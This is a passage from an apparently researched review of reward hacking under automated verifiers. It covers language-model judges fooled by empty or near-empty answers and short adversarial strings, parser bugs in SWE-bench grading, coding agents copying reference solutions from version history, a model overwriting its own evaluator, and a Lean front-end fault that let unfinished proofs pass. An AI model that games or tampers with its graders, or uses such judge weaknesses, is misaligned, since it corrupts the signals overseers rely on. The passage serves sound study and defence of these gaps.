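They also proved that training data alone cannot reveal the problem. A complete record of every prompt, response, verdict and update, with no information about correctness apart from the verdicts, would look the same whether all the accepted responses were correct or some were wrong, because the verifier gave them the same reward. No monitor that relies only on this record can reliably detect accepted errors, or identify which responses are wrong even if it is given that some are. No correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct answers.

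This means that a rising reward cannot show that the extraction step is finding everything. Monitoring can still be useful, because a person who reads the responses knows something about what a correct answer looks like, which is information the proof leaves out.

Moya and colleagues also ran a small experiment that comes close to testing missed extraction. They gave Qwen2-0.5B a sequence of digits and rules for replacing them. An answer was correct only if every replacement was right, but the verifier read only the last two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, and only 2.2% were correct.

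This was missed content, since a comparison of the whole sequence would have rejected the wrong answers. However, the researchers had made the gap very easy to find. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples, 30% of which were wrong answers that the verifier would accept. Each prompt also contained a hint with incorrect early digits and the correct final pair, so the model could pass by copying it. The experiment shows that training can make an existing exploit dominant, but not that a model would discover one.

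### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained a model against an extraction step with a systematic gap that the model had to find for itself. The arithmetic experiments added systematic errors to the verdict, and the security-policy experiments added random errors to the extraction. The digits experiment had a systematic gap in what the verifier read, but it taught the model to use that gap before training it against the verifier.

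The missing experiment would train two copies of one model with the same sound automated check. The extraction step would read every format for the first copy, but for the second it would always skip one format that the model already used occasionally. Readers who could see the full raw outputs of both copies would then count the violations. If the model learns to exploit the gap, violations in the skipped format should become more common in the second copy, while the check reports fewer violations overall. A fall in the readers' counts for both copies would suggest that the model had learned to follow the rule.

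Existing results suggest that exploitation is most likely when the model already uses a format fairly often before training and the extraction step misses that format almost every time. The model also has more to gain from the format when its ordinary answers often fail. If answers in the skipped format always pass, using it raises the chance of a reward by 60 percentage points when ordinary answers pass 40% of the time, but by only five points when they pass 95% of the time. The trains study fits this pattern, since 458 of the 498 shortcuts that Helff and colleagues counted were on the harder half of the tasks.

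If the skipped format does not interfere with the rest of the answer, a plateau seems more likely than a collapse. As with "Certainly", the model could keep doing most of the task properly but stop improving at whatever the verifier no longer checked. For the citation rule, this would mean useful answers in which some claims continued to lack citations. This prediction is based on experiments on other errors, and the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

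## Do language-model judges close the gap?

A judge model can recognise a correct answer in a form that no programmer anticipated. Developers use one in place of a rule-based verifier, or run it afterwards on the answers that the rules reject.

Huang and colleagues tested both arrangements on responses from a strong reasoning model. One judge was a general reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the other was General-Verifier, a model of the same size trained to verify answers. The table gives precision and then recall on two mathematics datasets.

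| Verifier | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 99.5%, 93.5% | 98.8%, 87.7% |
| General judge alone | 97.9%, 77.4% | 94.8%, 72.1% |
| Math-Verify, then general judge | 98.6%, 96.8% | 95.4%, 90.3% |
| General-Verifier alone | 99.1%, 96.5% | 98.0%, 95.8% |
| Math-Verify, then General-Verifier | 99.4%, 98.7% | 98.0%, 97.6% |

On its own, the general judge rejected more correct answers than Math-Verify, partly because it overthought easy cases. When run after Math-Verify, it accepted some correct answers that the rules had rejected. A judge in that position can overturn only rejections, so it can add false acceptances but not remove any. On Skywork-OR1, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 1.2% to 4.6%.

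Combining Math-Verify with the general judge still helped in training. Qwen2.5-7B's best average over six mathematics benchmarks was 57.3 with both, compared with 55.0 with Math-Verify alone, though training took about a quarter longer. On general science questions, adding a judge raised the score by 3.6 points.

Most of this gain probably came from better comparison rather than better extraction, because the prompt gave the judge the reference and an answer that another program had already extracted. With these, a judge can tell that 45° equals π/4, but it would have to read the whole response to recover an answer that the extraction step missed.

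In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a prompt that gives the judge the response itself. On VerifyBench, a public test of verifiers, GPT-4o gave the right verdict 94.2% of the time and Math-Verify 67.0%. On a harder version, GPT-4o scored 84.3% and Math-Verify 76.0%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Math-Verify, which parses mathematics, because VerifyBench also includes multiple-choice and text answers.

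Judges also tend to accept wrong answers, whereas rules tend to reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, which gives a J of 0.50. The rule-based checker in the same study had a J of 0.90. Some judges lean the other way. One accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A judge's errors can also change with the model it grades. One judge without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

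### Empty answers that pass

Zhao and colleagues discovered a serious weakness in language-model judges when a training run failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and the smaller model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of its responses contained only the same opening phrase, but the judge marked about 90% of all responses correct.

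They then gave a range of judges ten near-empty responses, which were blanks, punctuation marks or stock phrases that introduce a solution. They also gave each judge the question and the reference answer. The table shows how often some of these judges accepted the responses across five benchmarks. The last column gives the highest rate for any one response on any one benchmark.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
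|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Larger models were not reliably better. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low false-acceptance rates and agreed well with GPT-4o, while the larger ones were easier to fool.

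Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched for short strings that a model might plausibly write and that would make a judge accept a wrong answer. When a string replaced the whole response, the judge accepted at least one string on more than 90% of problems in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. This is a worst case, because a problem counts if any of hundreds of strings succeeds. When the researchers appended the strings to a wrong solution instead, the rate was 58.1% for one judge, 27.5% for another and at most 23% for judges based on Qwen or Gemma.

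Their training experiment is more relevant, because the model was given no strings and had to find the weakness itself. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 500 MATH problems with Qwen3-30B as the judge, using ten random seeds. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of its 8,000 outputs. Five of the ten runs collapsed, as did three of ten on GSM8K.

Across the 20 runs, the judge wrongly accepted 13,190 outputs, 88% of which were empty. One GSM8K run produced 5,629 of these false acceptances, so most runs had far fewer than the average. The researchers counted an output as correct if it contained the reference answer or a matching number, a rough test that could misjudge some outputs but not empty ones.

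A model can give an empty output on any problem, just as it could use the "python" keyword in the arithmetic experiments, and a small model that rarely solves a MATH problem has a lot to gain from doing so. When Li, Wu and Liu trained a 7-billion-parameter model, three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 false acceptances, all below the threshold for collapse.

### Does it help if the judge doesn't reason?

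Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their general judge to verify answers, and its precision and recall improved on the answers that Math-Verify had rejected. But when they used the judge to reward a model during training, the fine-tuned version did worse than the original. After about 450 steps, the fine-tuned judge's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the model being trained fell. That model had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text. Math-Verify did not prevent this, because every answer it rejected went to the judge.

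The best benchmark average in that run was 55.6, compared with 57.3 for the judge without fine-tuning. On general science questions, the trained model scored 35.9, down from 36.4 before training. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will hold up in training.

The researchers next tested 13 kinds of misleading answer on 471 problems. Generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning before deciding, were much easier to fool than discriminative ones, which give a verdict directly. The fine-tuned judge accepted 35.0% of answers with a misleading prefix, and another generative model accepted 77.9% of another kind of misleading answer. Two versions of xVerify, a discriminative verifier, accepted at most about 1% in the main categories. When xVerify judged answers during training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment.

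Huang and colleagues suggest that misleading text can steer a judge's written reasoning, but leaving out that reasoning isn't enough to protect a judge. Zhao and colleagues told their general-purpose judges to answer only yes or no, and Li, Wu and Liu's judges decided in a single token, yet many judges in each study were easy to fool. So xVerify's training may matter more than its lack of written reasoning.

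Asking a judge to reason also has mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues let Qwen2.5-7B reason and took a majority of five verdicts, it accepted 87.6% of near-empty answers on GSM8K, up from 12.8%. The same change reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 51.4% to 5.3% on a multi-subject question set.

### Which of these are extraction failures?

When a language-model judge accepts an empty response, the problem is usually a weak check rather than missed content. The response contains no answer to extract, so the comparison with the reference should fail. Zhao and colleagues' prompt even told the judge to reject unclear or incomplete solutions.

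General-Verifier failed differently. When Li, Wu and Liu used it to reward the small model, all five runs collapsed, and the verifier wrongly accepted about half of the outputs. Many responses stopped before reaching an answer, and the verifier generated one in its own reasoning and then accepted it. This extraction failure resembles insertion in network monitoring because the verifier added an item instead of losing one, so measuring extraction recall would not reveal it.

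Judges that reply with one word may do the same thing without showing it. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of near-empty answers fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning questions. If the researchers are right, some apparently weak checks are cases where the judge substituted its own answer for a missing one.

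A judge can also receive only part of an answer. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) compared ten models using several judges and capped each answer at 2,048 tokens. The cap cut off some of the longer answers, and Ayyagari warns that this affected how far the judges' rankings agreed. Those answers were cut off as the models wrote them, so the extraction step was not at fault. If the extraction step shortened a finished answer before the judge saw it, the judge would miss any violation in the removed part.

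No model in these training runs put a mistake where the judge failed to read it. Judges have also done the extraction without causing harm, as in the security-policy experiment.

### Misreading the judge

A judge's verdict is also text, and another program has to read it:

response → judge → judge's text → verdict parser → verdict

Using a language-model judge adds a second extraction step, reading the verdict from the judge's output, which can fail even when the judge has decided correctly. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports an example. The parser looked for "correct" before "incorrect". Since "incorrect" contains "correct", every rejection was recorded as an acceptance, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters appeared to answer every trivia question correctly. The researchers noticed the error because they had read transcripts with wrong answers.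 They changed the parser to match whole words and regraded the saved transcripts.

Reported rates of unreadable verdicts vary widely. When Ayyagari asked for verdicts in ordinary text, the parser failed on about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts. Ayyagari then used an interface that restricted the verdict to a few permitted values. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports no unreadable verdicts among 72,620 judged outputs. Zhao and colleagues could read at least 99.8% of each judge's verdicts on ordinary responses, so misread verdicts are unlikely to explain why their judges accepted near-empty responses.

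Pipelines also differ in how they handle a verdict they can't read. The stress-testing study scores it as a failure. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) leaves unreadable scores out of its comparisons. For every judge it tested, more than half of these cases occurred because the judge gave the score in words or ran out of space before giving one. The pipeline in *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) records an error and moves on to the next item without retrying.

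Leaving out unreadable verdicts can bias a score if they are not a random sample. Suppose a judge accepts 600 of 1,000 responses and rejects 400, but its rejections are longer and the parser can't read 100 of them. The reported acceptance rate is then 600/900, or 67%, although the judge accepted only 60%. Counting unreadable verdicts as rejections would give the right figure here, but would understate the rate if they were acceptances.

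Guessing a verdict from unclear output can also introduce errors. *SLMJury* (2026) tries six ways of reading a verdict, the last of which checks whether "correct" or "incorrect" appears later in the text. With that method, a judge that ended by calling an answer "not correct" could be counted as accepting it. Other pipelines are stricter. *JudgeSense* (2026) never assigns a malformed verdict to the nearest label and counts refusals separately, and *PRIMEAPE* (2026) treats conflicting verdicts as invalid and reports the share of verdicts that are valid.

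*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that some judges returned correctly formatted but empty records, which a parser accepts without error. If the record was supposed to list the problems in a response, and the rule is that the list must be empty, the response passes whether or not it has any.

### Hardening the judge

One response to these failures is to train the judge on the kinds of input that fooled it. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled them all as wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these and 160,000 ordinary graded responses. The resulting judge, Master-RM-7B, accepted 0.1% of the near-empty responses on average, and its agreement with human graders matched GPT-4o's.

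Most of that improvement came from ordinary training. An earlier judge, based on the same model and trained on only the 160,000 graded responses, already averaged 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the original model. The extra examples mattered more in the worst case, reducing the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

Hardening the judge against one set of inputs did not fully protect it against others. When Li, Wu and Liu tried their own strings on Master-RM-7B, at least one fooled it on between 2% and 10% of problems, depending on the benchmark. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-30B as their own defence, the success rate of strings the model had not seen fell from 98.3% to 0.4%, but strings from a fresh search brought it back up to about 10%. The same recipe did not help a Llama-based judge until the researchers balanced the training examples across nine kinds of string, which reduced the success rate from about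 30% to 10%.

In training, the hardened Qwen3-30B judge prevented collapse in all ten runs on MATH and all ten on GSM8K. Average false acceptances on MATH fell from 655 to 42 per run, and accepted empty outputs across both datasets fell from 11,594 to 74. On average, though, about 12% of the MATH outputs it accepted were still wrong. Two of the ten MATH runs also ended with very short outputs, so shrinking responses don't always mean that the model is exploiting the judge.

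Adding judges may help less than expected, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent ones.

### A wrong verdict or a bad rubric?

For open-ended tasks, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If a poor response gets a high reward, the judge may have misapplied the rubric, or the rubric may have listed the wrong criteria.

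Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then applied the same rubrics to the same responses. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured what share of them, by weight, all three models rejected.

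With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Some increase would occur even without exploitation, because once a model stops improving, more of its new credits come from random changes in the judge's verdicts. But such changes would not explain why the weak judge's rewards kept rising after the panel's had levelled off.

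The researchers had GPT-5.4 sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36.0%, the response met only part of the criterion. In 29.4%, the judge accepted something related but different. In the other 34.6%, the judge treated absent content as present, and about half of these were claims it had inferred from context. Inferring an unstated claim is the closest of these errors to an extraction failure, but again the judge added content instead of missing it. The proportions barely changed during training, so the model was producing more of the same errors instead of new kinds.

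A model can also influence a judge more directly. During early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), a model in training began praising its own responses, and the judge accepted the praise as true. The developers fine-tuned the judge and added two criteria for detecting such tricks, which they say solved the problem. The judge had the praise in its input, so the failure came from a weak check rather than missed content.

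Using a stronger judge did not fix the flaws in the rubric. After training with that judge on medical questions, the three leading models chose the trained model's responses over the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original's on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

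This is probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that rewarded a response for containing something, and only 8.6% to criteria that required the judge to verify a fact or confirm that something was absent. This imbalance also limits what the study can show about missed violations, because missing one raises the reward only if a criterion penalises it. Few criteria penalised violations, and none of the three categories of judge error covers missing one.

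## Can test results and formal proofs be misread in the same way?

Test results and formal proofs can also be misread, because a grader needs a program to find out what happened, and that program can get a correct result wrong. Checking them still takes much less interpretation than judging an essay, since a test passes or fails and a proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from fixed rules.

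### Reading a test log

When a model writes code, the grader usually applies the code to a copy of the project and runs a set of tests. It learns the outcome from the exit status, a number that a program returns when it finishes, or from the log, the text that the tests print. An exit status such as pytest's describes the whole run, so a grader that needs the result of each test usually has to extract it from the log:

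model's code → tests → log → log parser → list of results → verdict

Each task in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, gives an agent a real issue from an open-source Python project. The agent writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, which must pass both the tests that only pass once the issue is fixed and the tests that already passed before. SWE-bench extracts the test results with a hand-written parser for each project, and these parsers average 23 lines of code.

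In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that these parsers misread many logs. In Django, a web framework, some tests print their name on one line, then a description and the result on the next. The parser read only the line with the result, so it recorded the description as the test's name. In one Django task, it failed to parse 55 tests.

A better parser changed the lists of required tests in 164 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and in 271 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, a set that 93 software developers had screened for quality. With the corrected lists, 64 wrong patches that had passed on Lite failed, as did 79 on Verified. The tests themselves had not changed, so these are strictly cases of missed content.

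Most of the parsing errors did not affect a verdict. A wrong test name may do no harm if the parser makes the same mistake in every log. A test missing from the list is more serious, because a patch that breaks it can still pass every test the grader checks. More than half of the tasks on Lite had a faulty list. The published scores of the 44 agents there imply about 3,450 passing patches, so the parser errors exposed on Lite account for just under 2% of passes.

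Yu and colleagues also had a language model write extra tests and reviewed by hand the cases where a patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. The table compares the two corrections.

| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches exposed by the better parser | 64 | 79 |
| Wrong patches exposed by the extra tests | 170 | 92 |
| Wrong patches exposed in total | 176 | 169 |
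| Agents whose ranking changed | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

If the totals count each patch once, the extra tests also caught 58 of the 64 patches on Lite, so only six depended on the parser alone. On Verified, 77 of the 79 depended on it alone. The parser mattered much more on Verified, which experts had screened, perhaps because the screening covered the tests and the issue descriptions.

The ranking changes come from both corrections together, so they don't show the effect of the parser alone. Amazon's agent had led the December 2024 Verified leaderboard with 55.0%, followed by an agent called devlo with 54.2%. The corrections removed seven patches from the Amazon agent's total and three from devlo's, which left them tied at 53.6%.

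### Weak tests, copied solutions and tampering

The extra tests corrected a different fault. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data in either of its two inputs. The original test covered only the case where both inputs had missing values, and one agent's patch passed it but stopped with an error when only one input had them. This was not a parsing error, because no original test covered that case.

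Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that searched for such weaknesses. An attacker allowed repeated attempts found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, and on 18.4% with a single attempt. As with the malware scanners, these figures come from a deliberate search, so the share of ordinary patches that wrongly pass could be much lower. Repairing the tests was also difficult, as 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote for this purpose were defective and rejected the correct patch.

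An agent can also pass sound tests without doing the intended work. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks for what they call unearned passes. They confirmed a violation only when the record showed how the agent bypassed the task, that it did so knowingly, and that the bypass was relevant to its grade. The table shows the share of passed tasks with a confirmed violation on SWEBench Pro, another coding benchmark.

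| Developer | Earlier model | Highest rate | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Many of the violations came from agents that found the reference solution in the project's version history. In these cases, the patch may be correct, and the grader may have read every test result properly. The score is misleading only as a measure of the agent's ability to solve the problem.

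The models didn't all have the same access to the network or to version history, so the comparison is only descriptive. But on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, Fable 5 had violations on 24 and Fable 5.1 on 4, so the recent fall in violations at Anthropic is not just a result of the newer model passing fewer tasks.

Other audits have looked for gaps in benchmarks before agents exploit them. Luo and colleagues cite one called BenchJack, which earned near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving the intended tasks. Such a score measures how far a benchmark can be exploited, and may reflect several kinds of fault.

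Tampering is different because the agent changes the grader or its files. In one training experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated it. By the end of training, it exploited this in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. A better log parser would not have helped, since the model controlled what the parser read.

### What a proof kernel guarantees

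Formal proofs may seem safer than tests because a proof covers every case, while a test covers only the cases its author thought of. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey that presented RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, on the grounds that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or models write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. Its kernel makes the final check. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) explain in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the kernel guarantees only that a given proof establishes a given formal statement. A reader who wants to rely on the result has to check three other things.

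A proof check leaves open whether the formal statement means what the original problem meant. The kernel checks only the formal version, so it can correctly accept a proof of something else. A user of Lean's community forum also showed that code placed before a theorem can redefine a familiar symbol, so that a false statement looks like a true one.

The reader also has to know what the proof assumes. Lean proofs ordinarily rely on at most three standard axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. If a file adds the theorem itself as an axiom, a model can "prove" the theorem by citing it. Some proof methods rely on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and bugs in the compiler have allowed proofs of contradictions.

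Finally, the proof must actually have reached the kernel. Lean's front end reads the text that a person or model wrote, turns it into a form the kernel can check, and prints messages about any problems. Automated graders often read those messages:

proof text → front end → formal proof → kernel → messages → verdict

In this arrangement, the front end is the extraction step and the kernel is the check. Reading the messages is another extraction step, much like reading a judge model's verdict.

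### Faults in the statements

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to look for suspicious statements in five Lean benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. The programs produced 4,833 findings. The table gives the main types.

| Type of finding | Number | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Possible division by zero | 1,518 | Lean defines the result as 0 |
| Subtraction of natural numbers | 796 | Lean has no negative natural numbers, so 2 − 3 is 0 |
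| Function outside its usual domain | 540 | The square root of a negative number is 0 |
| Division of whole numbers | 538 | Lean drops the remainder, so 1/2 is 0 |
| Added axiom or unproved placeholder | 199 | A model can cite the statement as its own proof |
| Counterexample | 79 | The statement is false, so no valid proof exists |

The table omits some smaller categories, and one statement can produce several findings. Most findings are warnings that a person still has to assess. On ProverBench, a language model looked for safeguards that the programs had missed, and this second stage removed 35% of the findings.

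The total also includes duplicates, because it covers 13 released versions of the five benchmarks and many of these versions share problems. For example, two versions of miniF2F contain the same statements arranged differently, and each contributes 74 findings. Only 398 findings came with a machine-checked demonstration that something was wrong. ProverBench accounts for 208 of these, and all 199 findings about axioms and placeholders were in that benchmark.

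A FormalMath problem shows how Lean's arithmetic can change a statement. The problem defines one set as all numbers *a*² + 1 and another as all numbers *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers. In ordinary arithmetic, the second set contains everything in the first, along with the number 1. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, so *b*² − 4*b* becomes 0 whenever it should be negative, and the smallest number in the second set becomes 5. The first set still contains 2, so the second no longer contains all of it. The formal statement is therefore false, and no prover can prove it.

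Other mistakes make a problem easier. One Olympiad problem requires a proof of an inequality and the cases in which equality holds, but several versions of miniF2F include only the inequality. An early version of a CombiBench problem had contradictory assumptions. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a prover could prove the theorem without doing any of the intended mathematics. As with a vacuous pass, the theorem holds because no case meets its assumptions.

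Faulty statements can push scores in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 statements with proven faults and tested two provers on them. Neither prover solved any, but after the researchers corrected the statements, one solved three and the other solved two. Scores fell when they tested provers on a corrected version of ProofNet, which repairs statements that had been too weak.

These mistakes also occur in research mathematics. Harmonic's system Aristotle solved a weaker version of a problem than the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof.

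In a benchmark, someone writes the formal statement before the model starts, so a faulty statement is a faulty reference. A pipeline may instead translate a model's own answer into Lean before trying to prove it. That translation is an extraction step, and any condition it drops is missed content. Gupta and Joshi cite one such pipeline with a precision of 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong. That figure doesn't separate translation errors from other errors.

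### Proofs that never reached the kernel

In April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models for writing Lean proofs, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) reported that the larger model had solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, and that the smaller model had solved 13 that the larger one had not. The smaller model's proofs often used an unusual technique for handling the sizes of finite sets, which the paper presented as a skill the model had discovered through reinforcement learning.

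Zulip Chat Archive's *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025) records the discussion that followed on Lean's community forum. On May 1, a user who had tried the smaller model read two example proofs in the paper and pointed out that they seemed to prove nothing difficult. Another user, also reading the proofs, noticed that one proof ignored most of the theorem's assumptions.

Automated checks gave conflicting results. A separate checking program, the Kimina Lean Server, marked one of the examples as incomplete. But a user who reran all of DeepSeek's published miniF2F proofs at first found nothing wrong. Another user then identified an incomplete proof in the same collection. The rerun had missed it because it relied on messages from Lean 4.9.0, the same faulty version DeepSeek had used.

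By the next day, forum users had traced the fault to Lean's front end. The proofs used a command that searches for a useful step and, if it finds none, fills the gap with a placeholder. Lean normally warns about placeholders, but when a certain kind of type error was also present, the front end stopped before passing the theorem to the kernel and printed no warning. Huajian Xin, one of the paper's authors, wrote that the checker for DeepSeek's previous prover had relied on warning messages and that the new one should use the same method. Because there was no warning, the checker accepted the proofs.

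The theorem never reached the kernel, so the kernel made no mistake. This is missed content. It is also close to a vacuous pass, because a missing message can't break a rule that no message may report a gap.

In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) describes which other checks would have caught the fault. Building the whole project would not have caught it, and neither would running lean4checker on its own. That tool is normally the most reliable, but it rechecks only the theorems that Lean has saved, and Lean had not saved this one. Using Lean to list the theorem's axioms would have worked, but only because the output would have shown that no such theorem existed. A grading program that compared the file with a list of required theorems would also have reported it missing. Both of these checks would have caught the fault because they require a particular theorem to be present.

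Newer versions of Lean had already fixed the fault. Forum users found it only in versions up to 4.12.0, while Ammanamanchi and colleagues date the fix to 4.20.0. The difference may involve a second bug found during the investigation. In version 4.19.0, the command for listing axioms could report none for an unfinished proof, although Lean printed an error elsewhere. A grader that relied only on the list of axioms could therefore have avoided the first fault and still mistaken an unfinished proof for a complete one.

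The known damage was small. Rute counted at least three false proofs, one in miniF2F and two by the smaller model in PutnamBench. Forum users checked the 439 published miniF2F proofs more strictly and found only one false proof. It belonged to the validation set, so DeepSeek's main result of 88.9% on the test set did not change. The PutnamBench proofs were not public at the time, and it is unknown how many of the smaller model's 13 additional solutions depended on the fault. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, a later paper on a competing system, credits the larger DeepSeek model with 47 PutnamBench problems instead of 49. The two known false PutnamBench proofs don't explain the difference, because they came from the smaller model.

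### Did the model learn to use the fault?

DeepSeek could have reinforced the fault during training in two ways. It added proofs that passed verification to the data for later rounds of training, as in CAPE, and it rewarded accepted proofs in reinforcement learning. A false proof that the front end failed to pass on would have counted as a success in both.

Several details suggest that this happened. Ren and colleagues reported that the unusual technique appeared often in the smaller model's proofs but not in the larger model's, and forum users found that the technique helped trigger the fault. Xin had not seen the search command in any proof by the previous prover. The smaller model's scores also look odd. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 23 PutnamBench problems when it wrote proofs directly and only 11 when it reasoned first. For the larger model, reasoning first raised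 the number solved from 16 to 49.

One forum participant first called the combination of the command and the type error a coincidence, but changed his mind because the technique appeared in the proofs for no mathematical reason. Another wondered why the model hadn't used the trick more often if it could prove almost anything. The published miniF2F proofs contain a single case, but this is weak evidence of how often the model used the trick, because the number of published proofs matches the larger model's reported results and the technique was characteristic of the smaller one.

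This case is closer to the missing experiment than any of the controlled studies of training. The extraction step had a systematic gap, nobody had planted it, and there is no sign that anyone taught the model to use it. But no second copy of the model was trained with a sound verifier for comparison, and there is no public record of how often the false proofs appeared as training went on. Three known proofs fall far short of establishing Ammanamanchi and colleagues' conclusion that provers trained with reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". If DeepSeek kept the proofs from its training runs, it could recheck them and count how many at each stage had never reached the kernel.

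## How can missed content be found and the gap closed?

Several defences against missed content make the check fail when expected content is absent. A list of required theorems would have done this for DeepSeek's checker. Other defences leave the extraction step unchanged and measure what it misses.

### Using one parser

If a program acts on a model's output, the developer can parse the output once, check the result, and give the program that result instead of the raw text. The program then never receives an instruction that the parser missed. In GitLab's workspace flaw, for example, the Go program could not have found the inheritance option if it had received only the Ruby check's parsed output.

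Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, considered the network equivalent, running the detection software on every computer it protects so that it can use that computer's own interpretation of each packet. They set this idea aside because it gives up the main advantage of network monitoring, the ability to watch a whole site cheaply with a few monitors.

A shared parser helps less if the parsed data has to be converted back into text. In the Zoom flaw that Ali and Smith describe, the server parsed each chat message and wrote a new one for the recipient. It copied an invalid character into the new message, which the recipient's program then parsed differently than the server had.

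Sharing a parser does little when a person reads the output, because there is no second parser to replace. A developer could show the reader only the extracted claims and their citations, but this would discard the explanation that connects them. Sharing a parser also does little in training, because training reinforces the whole response, including anything the parser skipped.

### Normalising the input first

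Handley, Paxson and Kreibich instead proposed a traffic normaliser, a device that rewrites packets before they reach either the monitor or the target. If a sender transmits the same part of a message twice with different contents, the monitor cannot determine which version the target will use. The normaliser replaces the second version with the first, so the monitor and the target read the same message. They identified more than 70 such corrections, along with one ambiguity that normalisation could not resolve.

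They also considered having the monitor follow every possible reading, which works when there are only a few. But in one of their examples, four characters each arrive in two versions, which gives 2⁴, or 16, possible words. Twenty such characters would give more than a million.

Answer graders already normalise text, but usually only in their own copy, which makes the comparison more tolerant without changing what the reader sees. To work like a traffic normaliser, a grading system would have to convert each response to one plain layout and deliver that version to the reader as well.

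Normalising can damage legitimate data. A packet carries a limit on how many network links it may cross. If the limit is low, the packet may pass the monitor but expire before reaching the target. The normaliser can remove this uncertainty by raising the limit, but that breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that depends on low limits. Similarly, a program that converts a table into sentences might separate a number from its column heading.

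The normaliser also needs memory to track connections, and an attacker can try to exhaust that memory. Because all traffic passes through the normaliser, it can fail closed, unlike a passive monitor. However, *Network Intrusion Detection* warns that an attacker could exploit this to make the normaliser cut off legitimate connections.

### Strict formats and leftover text

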